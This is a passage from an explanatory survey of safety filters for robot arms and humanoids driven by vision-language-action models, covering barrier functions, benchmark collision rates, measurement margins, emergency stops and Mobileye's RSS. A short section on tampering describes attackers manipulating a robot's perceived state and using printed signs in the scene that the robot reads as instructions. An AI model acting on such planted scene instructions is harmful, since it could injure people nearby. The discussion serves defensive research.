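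ARIA changed course because AI was advancing quickly, and its stated reasons do not include failed trials on physical systems. The decision is therefore weak evidence against guarantees for robots, though it leaves their supporters without the demonstration they had hoped for. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme, as a precedent. Its verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs covered the software but not the rotor, the weather or the pilot, on which the crew's safety also depended.

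## What proven filters achieve when cameras supply the state

The theorems about barrier filters assume the robot's state is known, but at the dining table a filter has to rely on camera-based estimates of where the glass and the person's hand are. Since late 2025, several teams have tested barrier filters that work from such estimates by putting them behind VLAs and counting how often the robot still hits something.

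### From a camera image to a barrier function

AEGIS, the filter that *VLSA* introduced, leaves the VLA unchanged. At the start of a task it builds a simple model of one obstacle, and it then checks every command against that model:

1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and a camera image, and names the object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector looks for that name in the image and draws a box around the best match.
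3. Depth measurements turn the pixels in the box into points in space. Software adds points from a second viewpoint, discards the 20% that lie furthest from the centre, and keeps the largest cluster.
4. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the remaining points. Another ellipsoid, of fixed size, surrounds the gripper.
5. Twenty times a second, a barrier filter checks the VLA's command. Its barrier function is the distance from the obstacle's ellipsoid to a plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid. As long as this distance is positive, the plane separates the two.

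Under the theorem, the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the system has assessed the danger accurately and filtered the points precisely, the two ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper, and the gripper starts clear of the obstacle. In the proof, the barrier condition keeps the ellipsoids apart, so the gripper and the obstacle inside them stay apart too.

The theorem covers only step 5. It assumes that steps 1 to 4 have gone well, and most of the difficulty is in meeting that assumption. In step 3, for example, discarding the outermost points removes stray measurements but may also cut off the neck of a bottle, so that the ellipsoid no longer encloses the bottle. The theorem also covers only one obstacle, so at the dining table AEGIS would have to treat either the glass or the person's hand as the obstacle.

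### AEGIS in 1,600 simulated runs

To test AEGIS, its developers built a benchmark called SafeLIBERO. They took 16 simulated household tasks and made two versions of each, one with an obstacle beside the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. They ran each version 50 times, for a total of 1,600 runs. The policy was π0.5, a VLA that had learned the tasks without these obstacles.

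The AEGIS filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 17.1% to 68.9%. When the developers let the gripper move but not rotate, the share rose from 18.7% to 77.9%. With full motion, the filter also raised the task success rate from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer knocked over obstacles that then hid the target. In tasks with several stages, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. *VLSA* notes that the filter can push the arm into positions that are rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusual heights, from which the VLA may fail to recover.

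A filter with a proof of collision avoidance therefore had collisions in 31.1% of runs. *VLSA* attributes them mainly to perception errors: the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector got an object's position wrong, or step 3 removed too many points. The theorem also covers only the gripper, so it does not rule out the forearm hitting the obstacle. The paper does not report how many collisions each cause produced. *VLSA* also tests AEGIS on a real arm, but the results are presented as a video, with no collision rate.

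### Moving hazards

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS by covering the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, though the elbow and upper arm remain unguarded. The filter also tracks the hazard: four times a second, it measures how far the hazard has shifted in the image and moves the hazard's ellipsoid by the corresponding distance, without changing its shape.

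The simulated tests used six kinds of hazard motion. The hazard stood still, moved in a circle of radius 2.5 cm, moved back and forth over 30 cm, or moved once by 5, 15 or 30 cm and stopped. Moving hazards travelled at 5 cm per second. Each filter had 624 runs per kind of motion, and the table gives averages over all six.

| | Collisions | Robot touched the hazard | Task completed without a collision |
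|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 65.62% | 53.85% | 29.35% |
| AEGIS, rerun by Agarwal | 35.74% | 23.61% | 44.90% |
| Agarwal's filter | 27.27% | 13.17% | 50.43% |

A "collision" here means that the hazard was at some point more than 1 mm from where it should have been, summed over the three axes. The arm may have pushed something else into the hazard without touching it, so the table has a separate column for contact. The robot touched the hazard in fewer than half of the collisions that remained when Agarwal's filter was used, compared with 82% of those without a filter. The collisions were also milder. In the scenes with stationary hazards, the median displacement was 147.7 mm without a filter and 32.5 mm with one that guarded the same five parts of the arm.

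The advantage over AEGIS is statistically significant for collisions but not for tasks completed without a collision. Agarwal also reran AEGIS on the original SafeLIBERO scenes, with a different vision-language model to name the hazards, and collisions occurred in 30.75% of runs. AEGIS's developers found a similar rate, 31.1%, so the shortfall is probably not caused by one laboratory's set-up.

The filter also worked on a small real arm doing tasks such as putting a sugar cube in a cup while someone carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. If the filter made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. But 3 contacts in 16 runs are compatible with a true contact rate of up to 42% with the filter.

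With this protection, the robot completes somewhat fewer tasks. In the simulations with moving hazards, the overall success rate fell only slightly, from 62.93% without the filter to 61.38% with it, but the filter changed how runs failed. In the stationary scenes, the share of runs in which the arm avoided the hazard but did not finish the task rose from 1.50% to 21.94%. On the real arm, the filter reduced completed placements from 13 to 11.

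### How much of the loss comes from perception

If cameras caused all the remaining collisions, a filter with perfect information would prevent them all. Agarwal tested this by giving the simulated filter progressively better information about a hazard that moved 30 cm.

| What the filter used | Collisions |
|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% |
| The hazard's estimated shape and position at the start, never updated | 30.29% |
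| Estimated shape, motion tracked by camera | 22.44% |
| Estimated shape, true motion | 20.19% |
| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% |

Tracking the hazard lowered the collision rate by almost eight percentage points, although some of that difference may arise because the version without updates also described the hazard to the detector in different words. Perfect information would lower the rate by only four more points, so about four fifths of the collisions that remained with tracking would still happen. *VLSA* mainly blamed perception, but in this test better perception would have helped much less than that suggests.

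The remaining collisions have to come from the theorem's other assumptions or from events it never covered. Agarwal lists several of them:

- The theorem assumes a fixed hazard, and the barrier condition has no term for the hazard's speed. With the filter's gain of 10 per second, a hazard approaching at 5 cm per second can get 5 mm past the boundary, by the same calculation as for a gripper that moves faster than commanded. It also travels 12.5 mm between two position updates.
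- The theorem assumes continuous control, but the arm holds each command for a twentieth of a second.
- The filter predicts the forearm's movement from the command to the gripper. The arm has more joints than it needs to place the gripper, so its own controller may move the forearm differently.
- The filter sometimes finds no command that satisfies all its constraints. The program then logs the event and sends the VLA's original command to the arm.

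The last of these is a design choice, and an alarming one, because the filter switches itself off when the constraints are hardest to meet. An emergency stop is the obvious fallback, but stopping can also be dangerous. Agarwal does not measure how many collisions each broken assumption caused. Leaving parts of the arm unguarded probably contributed too. With exact information about the hazard, extending the protection beyond the gripper to the wrist and forearm lowered the collision rate from 21.94% to 14.44%.

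### Guarding everything the robot can see

AEGIS depends on a vision-language model to pick out the one dangerous object. Other filters from 2026 avoid this by treating nearly everything as an obstacle. They then need a way to exempt the objects the robot is allowed to touch, since a robot that avoids every object cannot pick up a plate.

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtain this information from the VLA itself. A VLA contains attention heads, components that determine which parts of the input the network uses at each step. One head in π0.5 focused on the object the arm was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, tracks every object in the scene and keeps the arm away from all but the one this head focuses on. If no object stands out clearly, it keeps the arm away from all of them. Reading the attention takes less than a millisecond, so KNOWS can update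 its list of obstacles at every step.

Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a simple filter that receives the obstacle's true position at the start and never updates it. When obstacles moved during the run, the collision rate averaged over the four groups of tasks was 71% for the simple filter and 27% for KNOWS. When obstacles stood still, the simple filter did better, at 21% against 27% for KNOWS. The researchers describe their barrier as a practical safety margin and not a formal certificate, because it relaxes one of the conditions that prove two ellipsoids are apart.

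KNOWS also loses some of the independence from the VLA that made filters attractive. If the VLA mistakes the person's glass for the cup it should fetch, the filter may make the same mistake and exempt the glass. In runs with another filter, Park and colleagues found that attention to the correct object early in a run predicted success well. Attention is therefore likely to be a less reliable signal in runs where the VLA is already going wrong.

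The Caltech researchers who had covered a whole arm with barrier constraints applied the same method to VLAs in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026). Their filter again calculates the barrier function from a map of the free space, but once the gripper picks up an object, it also treats that object as part of the arm. On SafeLIBERO, this raised the share of runs without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Without protection for the held object, that share was 76.7%, which suggests that many of the obstacles were at risk of being hit by what the robot was carrying.

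In the same team's rerun, AEGIS avoided collisions in 73.0% of runs, so VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as AEGIS. But AEGIS completed 68.1% of tasks and VLPSA 55.5%. The share of tasks completed without a collision was about the same, at 54.4% for AEGIS and 52.1% for VLPSA. The VLA sometimes kept reaching for an object that the filter blocked it from touching.

Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the map never understates the size of an obstacle. Their simulation had noiseless sensing, and they supplied the correct obstacle labels, but some collisions remained. They attribute these to obstacles the sensors could not see, held objects slipping in the gripper, and the simulator's invisible collision shapes, which were sometimes larger than the objects they represented. The arm hit these shapes in what looked like empty space and lost control of its motion.

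On a real arm with two laser scanners and two stereo cameras, VLPSA moved a banana into a bowl twice while a person and a ball kept getting in the way. The barrier function stayed positive throughout, but the robot computed it from its own map, so this shows only that the arm was safe according to that map. The paper gives no collision rate for the real arm.

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* tests a filter that reads obstacle positions directly from the simulator. The filter corrects a movement while the VLA is still generating it, so it can begin to steer around an obstacle up to ten actions ahead. It avoided collisions in 82.8% of runs. The paper compares this with 77.9% for AEGIS, but AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras. The collisions in the other 17% of runs are further evidence that knowing an obstacle's position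 is not enough to prevent collisions. The filter models only the gripper, and in one task its rough estimate of the distance to the obstacle may have left too little room.

The next table shows results for stationary obstacles in SafeLIBERO scenes.

| Filter | Source of obstacle positions | Parts guarded | Runs without a collision, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, full motion | Cameras, at the start | Gripper | 17.1% → 68.9% |
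| KNOWS | Cameras, at every step | Gripper | 17.7% → 72.6% |
| Agarwal's filter | Cameras, with tracking | Gripper, wrist, forearm | 16.6% → 73.0% |
| Constrained flow matching, translation only | Simulator | Gripper | 18.7% → 82.8% |
| VLPSA | Noise-free sensing, labels supplied | Whole arm and held object | 23.1% → 91.2% |

The teams defined collisions differently and used different control settings, so small differences between their results mean little. But the three filters that had to perceive the scene were all near 70%, and the two with privileged information did better. All five made the VLA much safer, but none came close to the zero collisions that a barrier theorem guarantees, even though the robot only had to avoid stationary household objects.

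### Adding a margin for measurement error

If engineers know how wrong an estimate can be, they can build the error into the theorem. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace the barrier condition with a stricter one. Let x̂ be the estimated state and ε the largest possible distance between x̂ and the true state. The filter must then choose a command u for which

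dh/dt ≥ −k·h(x̂) + ε·(L₁ + L₂·‖u‖),

with dh/dt also calculated at x̂. The constants L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the terms in the condition can change from one state to a nearby one. The second constant multiplies the size of the command because an error in the obstacle's position also makes it uncertain which direction leads away from it, and a wrong direction matters more at high speed. If some command always satisfies this condition, the true state stays in the safe set.

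For a gripper moving straight towards a keep-out boundary, the condition is simple. The basic filter with a gain of 10 limits the approach speed to v ≤ 10h, where h is the distance to the boundary. If the measured distance ĥ can be wrong by up to ε, the limit becomes

v ≤ 10(ĥ − ε).

The true distance is at least ĥ − ε, so a gripper that obeys this rule also obeys the original one. In Agarwal's stationary scenes, the median error in locating the hazard's centre was 20.8 mm. With ε set to that value, a gripper at a measured distance of 5 cm from the boundary may approach at 0.29 metres per second, where the basic filter would allow 0.5. It must stop approaching when the measured distance reaches 20.8 mm.

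However, the theorem requires ε to bound the largest error, and half of all errors are larger than the median. When the hazard moved, typical errors were almost 5 cm. With ε = 5 cm, the gripper would have to stop at a measured distance of 5 cm, and margins that wide around every object on a crowded table would leave few gaps for the arm. Conformal prediction can supply a value for ε, with the limits described earlier.

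The form of the margin also matters. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) finds two typical weaknesses in earlier methods. Filters that evaluate the barrier at the estimated state and subtract a margin tend to allow collisions when errors are large. Filters that look for one command that is safe in every possible state tend to be too cautious. If the obstacle might be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, no single swerve is safe in both cases, and the robot hesitates in front of it.

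Rober and colleagues propose a compromise filter that assumes the worst case for the part of the barrier condition that does not depend on the command, but uses the estimated state to decide which way to steer. They compared it with two other methods on a simulated drone, with 1,000 flights per method. When they tripled the measurement error, the collision rate rose from 0.1% to 17.7% for an ordinary barrier filter, and from zero to 15.7% for an earlier method that adapts its margin to the error. Their filter had no collisions at either error level. After it chooses a command, a quick calculation can often certify that the command is safe in every possible state. A faster version, in which a neural network supplies the margin, also had no collisions, but it has no formal guarantee.

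The team tested the neural version on a four-legged robot walking between two obstacles. The robot's estimate of how far it had walked was up to 18% too low, and the experimenters added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot avoided the obstacles in seven of ten trials with an ordinary filter and in all ten with the new one. The experimenters had set the error bound to cover both of these errors, whereas a robot in a home would need a bound for errors that nobody had planned.

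### When the filter guards the wrong object

All these methods assume that errors are bounded. If the vision-language model names the milk carton as the hazard instead of the glass, the filter fits an accurate ellipsoid to the carton, perhaps to the nearest centimetre. But that ellipsoid could be 40 cm from the glass, or the whole length of the table. A margin wide enough to cover every such mistake would cover the table, and the arm could not move.

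In Agarwal's tests, the filter guarded the wrong object in 6 of 624 runs because of the name the vision-language model chose. The overall collision rate was 22.44% both with the model's description and with a corrected one, so it did not reveal the problem. The wrong name was the same in all six runs and was for the object that the detector recognised least reliably. The error is therefore systematic, and a household that owns that object might see the filter fail repeatedly.

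Filters that avoid everything except the target can treat an obstacle as part of the target. On a real arm, VLPSA used an object detector to locate the banana and the bowl, and cleared those regions from its map so that the gripper could enter them. If the detector put the banana's box around a person's hand, or if the hand reached into the box, the map could show free space where the hand was.

Objects hidden from the camera cause a similar problem. Dean and colleagues assume that each measurement corresponds to exactly one state, which is false when a stack of plates hides the hand. A filter could allow for every place the hand might have reached, as some shields do, but only if the camera saw the hand before it was hidden.

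A light curtain avoids most of these problems because it stops the arm whether a hand, a plate or a milk carton crosses it, but it is little use at a table where the arm has to work beside someone.

### Tampering with sensors and scenes

The errors described so far have been accidental. An attacker could make the arm hit the glass by corrupting the robot's estimate of where the glass is, without finding a flaw in the barrier function. The filter would then correctly enforce its inequality for the false position.

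*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of attacks on robots and similar systems. Half of them (29) involve attacks on the signals that reach the sensors, such as patterns that confuse a camera or interference with a laser scanner. Only four involve direct attacks on the robot's stored description of the world, such as the positions of objects or its own joints. These numbers measure what researchers have studied, not how often attacks happen.

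An attacker can also change the scene without tampering with the sensors. A robot may read a printed sign correctly but wrongly treat it as an instruction. Even RoboGuard, which shields its rule-writing model from users' instructions, is exposed to changes in the scene. For a filter like AEGIS, anything that changes the name in step 1 changes which object the theorem covers.

Deliberate tampering also undermines the margins. Engineers estimate ε from errors that occur in normal use, whereas an attacker looks for the conditions that produce the largest error. Because the robot acts on each false observation, its next camera image is taken from the wrong place, so a small error can grow over many steps. Liu and colleagues add that physical attacks must still work despite changes in distance, lighting and viewing angle, and that evidence from real robots is weaker than evidence from digital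 tests.

They recommend more research on checking whether a robot's stored state agrees with its sensor readings and with its recent stored states. If the stored position of the glass suddenly jumped, for example, the robot would have reason to slow down.

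## When no safe action exists or the robot stops working

In Agarwal's simulations, a robot whose barrier filter had exact information about a moving hazard still collided in about 18% of runs, so better perception alone would not make it safe. Even a robot that knows where everything is may have no action that is both safe and useful.

### Inevitable collision states

Roboticists call a state an inevitable collision state if every path the robot could take from it ends in a collision. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines the set of these states, in slightly different notation, as

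X_ICS = {x : every feasible path from x, continued for ever, passes through a forbidden state}.

A plane in a narrowing valley may already be in an inevitable collision state while the nearest rock is a kilometre away, if it can neither turn round nor climb out. The gripper that was 30 cm from a hand and moving too fast to stop in time was also in one. When nothing disturbs the robot, the inevitable collision states are all the states outside the safe set.

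A safety layer cannot always keep the robot out of states where no safe action exists. If someone trips and falls towards the arm faster than the model allows, a collision may become unavoidable.

### Constraints that cannot all hold

A barrier filter has no solution when its condition requires more than the motors can deliver. In the toy arm example, the arm needed to brake at 3 metres per second squared but could brake at only 2.

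Two constraints can also conflict when the arm could easily satisfy either one alone. Put the gripper between a hand on its left and a glass on its right, 1 cm from the keep-out boundary of each, and let the filter's gain be 10 per second. The hand moves right at 0.3 metres per second. If u is the gripper's speed to the right, the conditions are:

- Hand: u − 0.3 ≥ −10 × 0.01, so u must be at least 0.2.
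- Glass: −u ≥ −10 × 0.01, so u must be at most 0.1.

No speed satisfies both constraints. If the hand were still, the gripper could stay where it was. The arm might escape by lifting the gripper, but the filter cannot use that option. The barrier condition depends only on how fast each distance is currently changing, and moving straight up initially changes neither distance.

Limits on force can make demands in different directions conflict. Suppose a car's tyres can provide 8 metres per second squared of acceleration in total. The car can brake at 6 or swerve at 6, but doing both at once requires √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that certain sets of barrier constraints always have a common solution, but the proof assumes that the commands have no limits.

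When the robot's commands are limited, *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) guarantees safety only while the filter's optimisation has a solution. In its setting, the optimisation can fail only in the corners of the permitted region, where two or more barriers reach zero together. Engineers can remove those corners until every remaining state has a command that keeps the robot inside. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (2022) says that checking whether several barriers are compatible is difficult in general, and proposes doing so before the robot runs.

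Another remedy is to add a constraint that steers the robot away from states with no solution. For example, it might keep the arm out of the gap between the glass and the hand. *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility of Optimal Control Problems Using Control Barrier Functions* (2020) develops this approach and warns that a badly chosen extra constraint can conflict with the others. Every such remedy also rules out some places where the robot could have worked.

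### Stopping a robot that has to balance

When a filter has no solution, a fallback must take over. For an arm bolted to the floor, the fallback is usually to stop, after which the power can go off. The right way to stop depends on the task, since an arm holding a tilted cup should level it first. *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that engineers should define approved exit states for autonomous robots in advance.

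A walking humanoid falls if it loses power, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the shutdown. If the centre of mass of a 100 kg humanoid drops by 70 cm, the fall releases about 690 joules, whereas the industrial limit for blunt contact with a hand is 0.49 joules. Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, was too close to a humanoid called Digit when it fell several years ago. According to Briefly's *Why iRobot's founder won't go within 10 feet of today's walking robots*, he has not dared to approach a walking humanoid since.

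Locking the robot's joints may leave it in an unbalanced pose, and stopping as fast as possible can tip it over. Ding and colleagues explain that a robot with one foot in the air generally has to finish its step before it can stand still, so the stopping time depends on when in the step the stop command arrives. Their Unitree G1 humanoid took 0.3 to 1 second to stop, and the whole system took up to about 1.1 seconds to respond. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, and the robot's work area measured only 3 by 1.5 metres.

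The robot also reached a balanced standstill in all twelve trials in which its radio link was cut, taking 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Twelve trials without a fall are compatible with a fall rate of up to 22%. A bigger problem is that the robot can stand still only while its balancing software keeps working, whereas a robot arm with its brakes on needs no software to stay still.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of its humanoid robot Digit that had an external safety controller and fell if communication with the controller failed. Agility then put a safety controller on board and added what standards call a category 1 stop. As heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, the motors then keep their power until the robot has come to rest without falling. The company did not consider this enough to protect people nearby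 and kept its deployed robots behind barriers.

A study group at the engineers' association IEEE (2025) sketched five levels of behaviour for emergency stops and power failures, as an example for future standards:

- **Level 0:** The robot cuts all power at once.
- **Level 1:** Brakes absorb the robot's energy.
- **Level 2:** The robot curls up, wherever it is, to cover dangerous surfaces and endanger a smaller area.
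- **Level 3:** The robot looks at its surroundings and plans a quick way to a safe state. A sub-level adds reserve power for doing this after the main supply fails.
- **Level 4:** The robot always moves so that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone, for example by leaning away from people.

Level 4 is the only one that protects people if the robot loses all power without warning. But it requires the robot to know where everyone is, and if people are on every side, there may be no safe direction to fall. Standards drafters have not settled these questions, and ISO still lists ISO 25785-1 as a committee draft.

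In September 2026, Agility unveiled a new Digit humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). The robot drops to its knees when someone comes round the corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). Kneeling presumably reduces how far it can fall, but the robot does not carry boxes while kneeling. The design also depends on detecting people, which Agility plans to do with an on-board Nvidia computer. Tech Briefs quotes a broader objection from the industry that a humanoid's core value is to touch things, which is hard to do under a safety principle of touching nothing.

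A different approach is to check continuously whether the robot can still stop safely, and to trigger the stop before it no longer can. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) define V(x) as the probability that a fixed fallback controller, starting from state x, brings the robot to a stable standing pose without a fall or a forbidden collision. They train a network to estimate V from simulated stops, sampling more from states where it makes mistakes. The monitor triggers the stop when the estimate drops below a threshold. A higher threshold catches more doubtful states but interrupts the robot's work more often. As with other learned filters, nobody has proved that the estimate is right in every state.

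### When the filter and the goal cancel out

A filter can also stop a robot when there is no emergency. Suppose the plates are straight behind a tall box. The policy keeps proposing to move forward, and the barrier filter limits the forward speed to ten times the remaining distance h. That distance then shrinks as h(0)·e^(−10t), so the gripper slows almost to a stop in front of the box. Moving sideways would get it round the box, but the policy hasn't proposed that, and the filter changes commands as little as possible.

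Engineers call this deadlock. The barrier theorem still holds, since the robot never enters an unsafe state, but the robot also doesn't clear the table. The VLA that kept reaching for an object VLPSA had blocked was stuck in much the same way.

A small sideways push can free a gripper stuck in front of a round obstacle, but the gripper may slide back if the obstacle is wide or hollow. A planner that looks further ahead can choose a route around such an obstacle. Neither remedy requires assumptions about people if the obstacles don't move. If the obstacle is a person who is also waiting for the robot to move, the planner has to predict what that person will do.

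### Freezing in a crowd

In 2010, Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem". In their definition, quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), the planner decides that "all forward paths are unsafe" once the surroundings become complex enough. The robot then stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

One cause is that the area a pedestrian might occupy grows quickly when the robot allows for every movement they could make. If a pedestrian may walk in any direction at up to 1.6 metres per second, half a second later they could be anywhere in a circle of 2 square metres. After two seconds the circle covers 32 square metres. If people are scattered at random, with an average of one per 5 square metres, the circles leave about 67% of the floor free after half a second, but only about 0.2% after two seconds. A robot that can stop quickly only has to predict half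 a second ahead to avoid a collision, but it may have to predict much further ahead to find a way through.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work arguing that a robot can freeze even if it knows everyone's exact path in advance. People in a dense crowd get through by making room for each other. A planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap, although one would open if the robot moved forward.

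The remedy is to model people and the robot as avoiding each other, which adds the assumption that people will cooperate. That is reasonable for commuters who can see the robot, but someone looking at a phone may not step aside, and a toddler may step closer. At the dining table, the equivalent assumption would be that people pull their hands back when the plates approach.

*Frozone* (2020) predicts where pedestrians are likely to block the robot and steers around that zone early, without assuming that they will cooperate. The method relies on short-term predictions of where people will walk and on enough free space for a detour. It is designed for crowds of up to about one person per square metre, and the paper acknowledges that in denser crowds a robot can hardly avoid freezing without people's help.

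Performance drops well before a robot stops completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* cites a threefold loss of performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another experiment in which robots did not freeze until the density reached 0.55. It adds that robots can also make the opposite mistake of merging with pedestrians too fast.

### Promising only not to cause a crash

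If no action can satisfy a guarantee, designers can promise less. The best-known example is *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They wanted a proof because demonstrating a rate of one death per billion hours through test driving alone would take some 30 billion miles. But a car surrounded by other cars on a busy motorway can do nothing to rule out a crash, and it can avoid such situations only by staying parked.

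Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is therefore meant to guarantee only that the car will not cause a crash. It turns five rules into mathematics: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

For the first rule, RSS considers a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. The car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only as hard as the rules require. The minimum safe distance is

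d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the greatest acceleration during that time, b_min is the least braking by the rear car, and b_max is the greatest braking by the front car.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. During its reaction time, the rear car travels 10 + 0.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, about 40 metres.

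If the distance becomes too short, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a rear car that does so never hits the car in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for this kind of driving with KeYmaera X, a program for proofs about continuous motion.

RSS also avoids the conflicts that can leave a barrier filter without a solution. In the single-lane case, each nearby car only sets an upper limit on acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate and brake at once. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left that requirement out, so the front car has no duty under this rule to escape a crash from behind, even when it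 could.

### Whether blamelessness is safety

Knowing that someone else caused a crash does little to help the person injured in it. In 2023, for example, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues can reply that no car on a shared road can be guaranteed to avoid crashes that others cause, and that their fifth rule still requires it to avoid them where possible. If every driver followed the rules and the assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

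A harder objection is that the choice of parameters determines who is to blame. Lowering b_max, the hardest braking assumed for the front car, from 8 to 6 m/s² shortens the safe distance from 40 to 32 metres. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car may hit it without having broken a rule. Raising b_max extends the guarantee to harder braking, but if b_max is infinite, the rear car must stay 65 metres back, as if every car in front were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

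Blame can also be hard to establish. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) proves a similar theorem for cars that receive information late, and finds that two cars may then calculate different start times for the dangerous situation.

The RSS guarantee that a car never causes a crash is a safety property in the technical sense, because it means that something bad never happens. But limiting the guarantee to crashes the car causes doesn't reduce the number of injuries. It only moves some crashes, in the earlier sum of harms, from violations of the specification to harm that the specification does not forbid. Industrial standards similarly count a stationary arm as safe even if someone walks into it. Such a guarantee is most defensible when the other party could have prevented the crash, which is true of a driver who cuts in recklessly but not of a toddler who runs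 into a robot. Regulators should therefore count every injury, including those for which the robot was not to blame.

### The measured price of caution

When a humanoid is told to stop, a controlled collapse may be safer than a failed attempt to stay upright. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained one network to stop a Unitree G1 and two others to predict whether stopping would work. One estimates the probability of success from earlier attempts. The other learns a danger score from the robot's height, tilt and speed, using a recursion like the one in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. If either predicts that stopping will fail, the robot damps its joints and sinks to the ground.

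In simulation, the robot stopped upright from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, and the limit of recovery was around 2 to 3 metres per second.

The judges approved 3.89% of the stops that would fail, and 99.78% of the stops they approved succeeded. If both figures refer to these same runs, the judges approved only about 65% of the stops that would have worked. They would prevent about 6,100 failed stops but make the robot collapse about 66,500 times, and in about 60,000 of those cases it could have stayed standing. Using the judges is worthwhile only if a failed stop does about eleven times as much harm as a controlled collapse. Long and colleagues did not measure that ratio, and neither judge's decisions depend on where people are standing.

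A less cautious threshold might do better. In another simulation, they ordered stops near the riskiest moment of 59 recorded movements, ten times each. Where the peak danger score was at most 0.6, only 9 of 510 stops failed. Where it was at least 0.85, 45 of 50 failed. Refusing only the stops in the second group would have prevented 45 failures and given up 5 successes. Their calibrated threshold for the same kind of score was far stricter, at −0.34. The 0.85 limit looks good partly because it was chosen with the outcomes already known, so it would need a test on new movements.

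## Whether unsafe states can be specified correctly

For every safety layer, someone has to decide beforehand which states count as unsafe. Engineers could prove that a robot follows the resulting rule, but not that the rule is a good one. For example, a humanoid that sinks to the ground when it cannot stop upright follows a rule about which outcome is safer, and that rule is the same whether or not a child is standing beside it.

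### Five ways to get a specification wrong

Suppose the arm at the dining table has perfect sensors and an accurate model, and that a safe action always exists. It can still cause harm while obeying all four rules in its specification: keep the gripper at least ten centimetres from people, never carry drinks over anyone's lap, put things down only on the kitchen counter, and stop if anything unexpected happens.

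The people who wrote the rules may have left out a hazard. If no rule covers fire, for example, a robot arm can carry a paper napkin through a candle flame without breaking any rule.

A rule can also measure the wrong thing. The ten-centimetre limit is meant to prevent injury, but the arm measures it from the gripper, which may be holding a fork that sticks out 15 cm. If the gripper is 12 cm from a person's hand, the arm satisfies the specification even if the fork is stabbing the hand. Many harms have no obvious measurement. Tabbara and colleagues list toppling an object indirectly, destabilising a stack and putting something heavy on a fragile surface, none of which can be defined by a fixed distance.

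Whether a rule is right can depend on the context. A rule that allows a robot to put a glass on the counter is usually right, but not when the glass would land on a hob that has been left on. *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) describes test tasks built around such cases. Small changes to harmless instructions make the tasks dangerous, and in many of them each object and action would be harmless on its own.

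A state that engineers chose as safe may be dangerous. For example, a robot arm might stop and lock its brakes when it meets unexpected resistance, which is usually sensible. But if the arm is lowering a stack of plates and the resistance comes from someone's fingers underneath, locking the brakes keeps the fingers trapped.

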